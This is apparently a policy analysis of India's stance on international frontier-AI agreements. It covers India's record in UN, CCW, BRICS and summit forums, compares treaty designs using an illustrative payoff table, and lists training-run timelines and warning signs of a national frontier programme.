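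The choice of forum also matters in practice. The CCW decides by consensus, so India or any other member can block a new rule, whereas a majority in the General Assembly can start a process even if a few states object. Indian diplomats have good reason to remember that supporters of the nuclear test ban got round India's veto in 1996 by turning to the Assembly.

A year later, India abstained on a General Assembly resolution that arranged consultations in New York. The change from opposition to abstention is small, but it shows that India's position can move when most other countries disagree with it.

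The CCW's own talks have produced little, and India has lost nothing as a result. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that António Guterres urged more than 120 countries at the CCW's review conference in November 2026 to negotiate a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states wanted a binding agreement. But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from arms producers such as the United States and Russia led to a weaker text, which left open whether any future rules would be binding.

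India has also kept its distance from REAIM, a series of summits on the responsible use of military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. It endorsed neither the call to action from The Hague nor the 2024 blueprint from Seoul, although neither was binding. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed. The United States and China did not, and India again seems not to have signed.

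The refusals do not come from hostility to human control itself. Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that in November 2026 India's ambassador to the UN, Harish Parvathaneni, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict. India seems willing to state the principle but not to let other states define what its forces must do to meet it.

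India seems willing to be outvoted when its own region is involved. On 2 November, India and Israel were the only countries to oppose a UN draft on regional control of conventional arms, which Pakistan had co-sponsored and 180 countries supported (The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026)). Indian officials would therefore be less likely to accept an AI agreement if they saw it as arms control than if they saw it as product safety or trade.

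### The UN and BRICS

India has supported the UN's civilian work on AI from the start. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI, and the panel can summarise evidence but cannot prescribe policy. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, is a member of the panel.

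Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, spoke for India at the first dialogue, in Geneva on 7 July 2026. He said that the discussion had to happen at the UN and that AI governance should preserve human oversight and prevent misuse, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He also said developing countries would have to close "glaring capacity gaps" before they could participate meaningfully. Singh called the dialogue a deciding forum, but the General Assembly gave it no power to make decisions.

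India has taken similar positions in BRICS. In July 2025, BRICS leaders called for AI governance with the UN at its core and warned that the proliferation of separate initiatives could worsen existing inequalities. The group's foreign ministers repeated the point that September at a meeting India chaired. They wanted rules that took account of national policies and sovereignty, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025).

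During India's 2026 chairmanship, BRICS shifted its emphasis towards access to AI. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that in May the foreign ministers called for cooperation to make AI resources more widely available. In INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), the members' science academies complained that a few countries and firms held most AI capability. Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, reports that the leaders recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth in their September declaration.

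Modi was more pointed than the joint text. He said developing countries should become a "rule shaper" instead of a "rule follower" and asked for equal participation in setting international rules for AI, cyberspace and biotechnology, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026). He was complaining about who writes the rules, not about having them, which leaves room for an agreement that India helps to draft. The same complaint would apply to a finished text that Washington and Beijing asked India to sign.

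BRICS statements are weak evidence of India's own preferences, because every member, including China and Russia, has to agree to them. But India's own statements also emphasize the UN and access.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

The closest India has come to a real choice about frontier rules was September's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for compulsory testing before a model's release, with independent evaluators. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed capability thresholds.

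India had not signed the call when the Dutch government published it on 22 September. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan had not signed either. So India's absence was normal for a large power. It is harder to explain as solidarity with the Global South, because Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates had signed, and the last two are members of BRICS.

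Jaishankar's remarks in New York that day suggest a reason. He warned that the changes AI brings must not create new divides, and India urged developing countries to use their existing platforms to press their concerns, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026). The drafters had tried to address this worry by asking for stronger oversight without a wider gap in access, and for scientific capacity in every region. Either India found these assurances too vague, or it had other objections, such as to compulsory testing or to Norway and Finland leading the text.

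In November the signatories of the Paris Call committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. India is not known to have joined them. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the earlier work it builds on as the Seoul summit, two G7 initiatives, a Security Council meeting and the September call. It omits the New Delhi summit, although that was the largest AI meeting of the year and India had been France's partner in the previous one. Work on frontier safety was going ahead in groups where India had little part, as Modi had complained.

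As of early December, India does not seem to have given a specific answer to Guterres's request for a framework within a year or to Andy Burnham's Manchester Compact. Guterres's plan fits India's stated preferences better because it would go through the UN. The G20 would also suit India, which held the presidency in 2023 and has a veto in practice because the group works by consensus.

### Rules at home

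India has no law that limits the size of a training run or requires a licence for one. In November 2025 the IT ministry published its *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a committee under Ravindran, the scientist who joined the UN panel. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint", which the committee explained as preferring responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal. The committee listed loss of control over AI systems among the risks but recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for now.

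The government has been stricter about what AI systems produce. Since February 2026 it has required online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. It once tried to control the release of models too. In March 2024 the ministry told platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups and investors protested. They would probably object at least as strongly if companies needed a licence to train models.

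The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, is a network of universities and other partners that do research and develop tests. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or to stop a training run. India was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members, including Kenya and Singapore. The IndiaAI Mission's entire safety budget of ₹20.46 crore would pay for only about 170 H100s for a year at ₹139 an hour each.

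These gaps would not prevent India from joining an agreement. Article 253 of the constitution lets Parliament pass any law needed to carry out a treaty, even on matters that normally belong to the states. Parliament did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2000, with an act that provides for inspections and penalties. But India would start with few officials who know how to inspect a training cluster, and would have to train more or accept foreign inspectors instead.

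### What India has not been asked to accept

Nobody has yet asked India to cap a training run, register its chips or admit inspectors to a data centre, and no government has offered it anything in return, such as guaranteed chips or access to models. Its signatures on the summit declarations are therefore weak evidence of what it would do if signing imposed such obligations. A government could have signed all of them whether it planned a frontier programme or was willing to accept strict limits.

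The refusals are more informative, though they support different conclusions. India voted against even a report on autonomous weapons, which suggests that it would be suspicious of any AI process that might lead to binding rules for its armed forces. The September call was not specifically about weapons, and India still did not join the first signatories. But most of the countries with large AI industries did not join either, so India may only have been waiting for them.

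Indian diplomats spent thirty years defending the country's option to build nuclear weapons, but no Indian official has publicly claimed a similar right to train frontier models without limit. India asks for access to AI and a role in writing the rules. An agreement could give India access without that role, and India has not had to decide which matters more.

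## Which terms would draw India in or keep it out?

India would probably refuse a treaty that preserved the current AI leaders' advantage, but it might well join one that also held China back. It would have good reason to join an agreement that allowed chip sales only to members, unless it had already bought enough chips.

### A simple comparison

The comparison below is an original illustration with invented numbers, and it does not come from any published proposal. India stays out if

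value of training freely × chance of getting chips > value of membership + penalties for refusing

The value of training freely is what India would gain, if it had all the chips it wanted, from runs that the agreement forbids or supervises. That value may be small at present. Analysts cited in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say India is not yet pushing the frontier and that wider adoption is a more immediate concern. The value would be negative if India's leaders came to share MIRI's fear that a model from such a run could kill everyone.

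The chance of getting chips covers both chips already in India and later purchases. It multiplies the first term because freedom to train has no value to India without chips.

Membership could give India access to models and chips, restraints on its rivals (mainly China) and a voice in the rules. Access could be valuable even if India never owned a frontier model. The research group Forethought argues that most of AI's economic surplus may arise outside the United States, because AI has to be combined with local factories, workers and expertise. The burden of admitting inspectors could outweigh the value of a voice in the rules.

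The penalties are sanctions and trade barriers. They exclude the loss of chips, which the chance of getting chips already covers.

| Term, in points | Leaders keep their lead | One cap for all | Chips only for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of training freely | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Chance of getting chips | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Total for refusing | 50 | 50 | 12 |
| Access to models and chips | 20 | 25 | 30 |
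| Restraint of rivals | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Voice, less the cost of inspection | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalties for refusing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total for joining | 20 | 65 | 40 |
| India's choice | Refuse | Join | Join |

Only the ratios between the points matter. Real proposals also mix the three designs. The MIRI draft, for example, sets one cap for all and allows chip sales only to members.

### A treaty that keeps the leaders ahead

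A treaty could let American and Chinese developers keep what they have and bar everyone else from catching up. The leaders could offer payment in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) suggests that leading states could share profits and useful technology with other countries to keep them from starting risky projects of their own. A country that trusted the offer might gain more from it than from a race it would probably lose. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a similar approach to chip exports, which would sort countries into tiers, give India better treatment, and use chips as leverage for deals with swing states.

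In the table, refusing this treaty scores 50 points for India and joining scores 20. India would still refuse if the value of access doubled. To change that, the penalties would have to more than quadruple or the chance of getting chips would have to fall below 20%, so the leaders would need to rely on coercion.

One objection is that India has already refused a treaty of this kind, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Dennis and colleagues themselves cite as a safety measure that created lasting inequality. Even Indians who want a pause in AI development worry about such inequality. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed slower progress, MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, urged India to support a temporary pause, with independent evaluators inside the companies. But he added that a pause must not become a way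 for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead.

The leaders could answer that India accepts unequal terms when they favour it, as it did in the ozone treaty. That answer works only if India trusts the payments to continue. Dennis and colleagues note that only a handful of rich countries have met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Brookings cites the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models as an example of the risk superpowers pose to middle powers. India would give up its freedom to train in exchange for access that a foreign government could quickly withdraw.

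### One cap for all

In the table, India joins a treaty with one cap for everybody because joining is worth 65 points and staying out is worth 50. Joining scores higher mainly because the cap would also bind China. Without the restraint on rivals, joining would be worth only 35 points and India would refuse. It would also refuse if its chance of getting chips rose to 70%. Neither halving the value of access nor removing the penalties would change India's decision by itself.

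Several proposals combine common rules with shared benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy AI systems and distribute them. Membership would be a reward for accepting regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes joint research laboratories. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled transfers of computing power, algorithms and data, along with development funds run through the UN and the World Bank.

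Some of these benefits would suit India badly. The 2026 proposal bases its approach to technology transfer on the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires rich countries to encourage transfers to the least developed countries. India is not one of them. Subsidised access to models would be more useful. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model through its developer's API cost about $18 a month in early 2025, or 9% of India's monthly GDP per person.

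India would probably object most to two governments controlling a cap that applied equally to every member. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the whole treaty between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. The head of the technical body could also change the training limit with immediate effect for 30 days. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. The NPT requires three months' notice and has no clause about surrendering or disabling equipment.

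Many of the terms are open to negotiation. Scher and colleagues leave room for more countries on the governing council, and expect states with large economies or armed forces to join only if the treaty serves their interests. The draft allows exceptions to the cap for activities that the technical body considers safe, which might cover a large model for Indian languages. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. The inspected country would have to approve the inspectors for a short-notice inspection of a suspected site.

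A permanent seat on the council would probably matter more to India than any development fund, because India could then veto any reduction in the limit. But China, which has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, would be reluctant to give it a veto over AI. Giving all large members a vote on amendments might be easier to negotiate.

### Chips only for members

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits. They would also stop outsiders from undercutting them, partly by restricting exports of chips and cloud computing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states found to comply with an international AI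 agency's safeguards.

India would give up little by joining on O'Keefe's terms. Its developers could still train large models that met the safety standards, so training freely gets only 60 points in the table. Each government would write the common standards into its own law, and experts and other members would review the results. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, already works this way. India joined it in 2010 and went through its latest review in 2024.

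India would also be closer to joining if the agreement grew out of Pax Silica. India, Japan and South Korea all signed the group's November declaration, and Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the Netherlands is expected to join. The group would then include all the main places that make AI chips or chipmaking machines except Taiwan.

The MIRI draft has harsher trade rules. Members would withhold AI chips from outsiders, and would need the coalition's permission to sell them any other chip made at 28 nanometres or finer, or the machines for making such chips. India's phone factories import these chips, and Tata's new plant at Dholera is meant to make 28-nanometre chips. Refusing to join could therefore hurt India's phone and chip industries as well as its AI work.

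In an essay on countries that stay out of an agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests further penalties. Members could ban imports of AI services from those countries, which would threaten part of India's software trade. They could also make it a crime for their citizens to help with forbidden research abroad, so an Indian engineer with an American passport would risk prosecution by returning to join a frontier project.

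The draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Its precedents include attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. India has them, so a threat to bomb Jamnagar would not be credible, though a threat of cyberattack might be.

India could fairly object that such an agreement would offer it chips it can already buy. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could impose new trade controls and then offer to lift them in exchange for concessions. India could also defeat that threat by stockpiling chips before the controls began. If a stockpile raised its chance of having enough chips to 80%, refusing to join would be worth 48 points to India, compared with 40 for joining.

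The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that outsiders' chips wear out and become obsolete, though that would take years. The offer would be more effective if it came before India's large clusters arrive in 2027 and 2028 and included guaranteed chip deliveries, which Indian buyers can't get now.

O'Keefe identifies a harder problem, which is that shared benefits have to be generous, but a country must not be able to leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it received. India wants assurance that no supplier can take them back. Scher and colleagues mention chips with built-in locks that need regular approval from several governments. If India were one of those governments and no single country could block approval, such locks might reassure both sides. Nobody has yet shown that the locks would withstand a determined state's attempts to break them.

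### If China joins or refuses

China's decision whether to join matters most for the common cap. If China refused, India would almost certainly stay out, because joining would mean limiting itself while its main rival carried on, and because India might be able to buy Chinese chips.

An agreement based on chip sales depends less on whether China joins. The table already assumes that China is outside. If Chinese suppliers raised India's chance of getting chips from 20% to 40%, refusing would be worth 24 points, still less than the 40 points for joining. O'Keefe warns that his plan would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and stayed out. India's answer could also change once Chinese chips were plentiful.

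If China joined the agreement, India would benefit from limits on its rival but would have to accept Chinese influence over the rules. It seems to want the limits without the influence. In 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai with 29 participating countries. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, reports that India stayed out although many BRICS members joined, and suggests that security concerns were one reason. India would therefore be more likely to accept a treaty that subjected China to international inspections than one under which Indian training runs needed approval from Chinese officials.

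### Between joining and refusing

India could sign with reservations, which are formal statements that certain clauses do not apply to it. It would probably want to exclude military computing. Other members might accept lighter inspection of a few defence sites, but a complete exclusion would let India move a forbidden training run to a military site. Many arms treaties allow no reservations to their main articles for this reason.

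India could also follow the limits without signing. Scher and colleagues describe how Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT, considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. They suggest the same arrangement for Taiwan's chip industry. India could do the same without endorsing rules it thinks unfair. The MIRI draft would still treat India as an outsider when it wanted to buy chips. The Secure Chips Agreement might not, if complying with the safeguards was enough to qualify.

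A separate bargain could go further, with India registering its largest clusters and capping its training runs in return for chips. The 2008 nuclear exception for India is an obvious model. But other countries would ask for the same terms, and China could veto the deal if it jointly ran the coalition.

India might be most tempted to join late. It could watch whether the great powers kept their promises, use its existing chips in the meantime and demand concessions in return for signing. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the founders to pay most of the early cost of monitoring, which would make joining later cheaper and give India another reason to wait. Negotiators could reduce the temptation by offering early members more chips or a larger say in the first revision of the rules.

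India's past behaviour fits the middle options better than open defiance. If the United States and China presented India with a finished treaty, it would probably refuse to sign, keep its largest training runs below the limit for a while and bargain for chips. India would not become a haven at first, but the arrangement would last only as long as its government found it useful.

### From refusal to a large run

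India could exceed a low cap within weeks, but a training run at today's frontier would take it years. The computing times in the table assume 40% of peak speed. The last column is a rough estimate that also includes time for preparation and failed attempts.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Indian cluster | Computing time | From decision to finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, the MIRI limit | Sarvam's 4,096 H100s | 7 days | One or two months |
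| 2 × 10^25, about GPT-4 | Yotta's 8,192 H100s | 71 days | About six months |
| 5 × 10^26, about Grok 4 | Reliance's first 44 MW, due in early 2027 | 263 days | A year or more after opening |
| 5 × 10^27, the frontier of late 2027 if the trend holds | A gigawatt site, which no Indian owner has started to fill | 116 days | Four years or more |

A lack of skill could delay the larger runs by more than these estimates allow for. Sarvam's biggest published run used less than 10^24 FLOP, and going straight to 5 × 10^26 FLOP would probably involve at least one failed run. Reliance would also have to take its chips away from paying customers for nine months.

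Building a new cluster would take longer still. Jamnagar's first 44 MW will have taken about two and a half years from its announcement. So the other members would have time to react to a project that began only after India refused, but much less if the clusters already existed.

### Signs to watch

The most useful physical sign of frontier training would be a single Indian-owned cluster with tens of thousands of chips and fast links between the racks. Jamnagar could become the first, but its size alone would be weak evidence of training because Reliance plans to serve customers from it. Large orders for network equipment that inference does not need would be stronger evidence, as would one user booking the whole site for months.

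Disputes over export licences would be another sign, but India can buy most chips without a licence today, so the United States would have to change its rules first. Complaints about delays would then mean little. It would be much more serious if India refused to let American officials check what the chips were running, rushed to order chips just before new restrictions, or made a large purchase from Huawei.

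A state programme would show up in the budget. It would be a warning sign if the government gave most of the proposed ₹20,000 crore fund to one developer at one site, especially under the defence ministry or the prime minister's office. Dividing the fund among states, universities and start-ups would suggest that there was no such programme. Another warning sign would be experienced researchers returning from American laboratories to join a single Indian project.

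As of early December 2026, only the first of these signs is partly visible, at Jamnagar. The United States and India have no known dispute over licences for AI chips, and the fund is still a proposal.

All of these signs concern large projects, but a training run just above the MIRI limit could finish without a new building, an import licence or a line in the budget.
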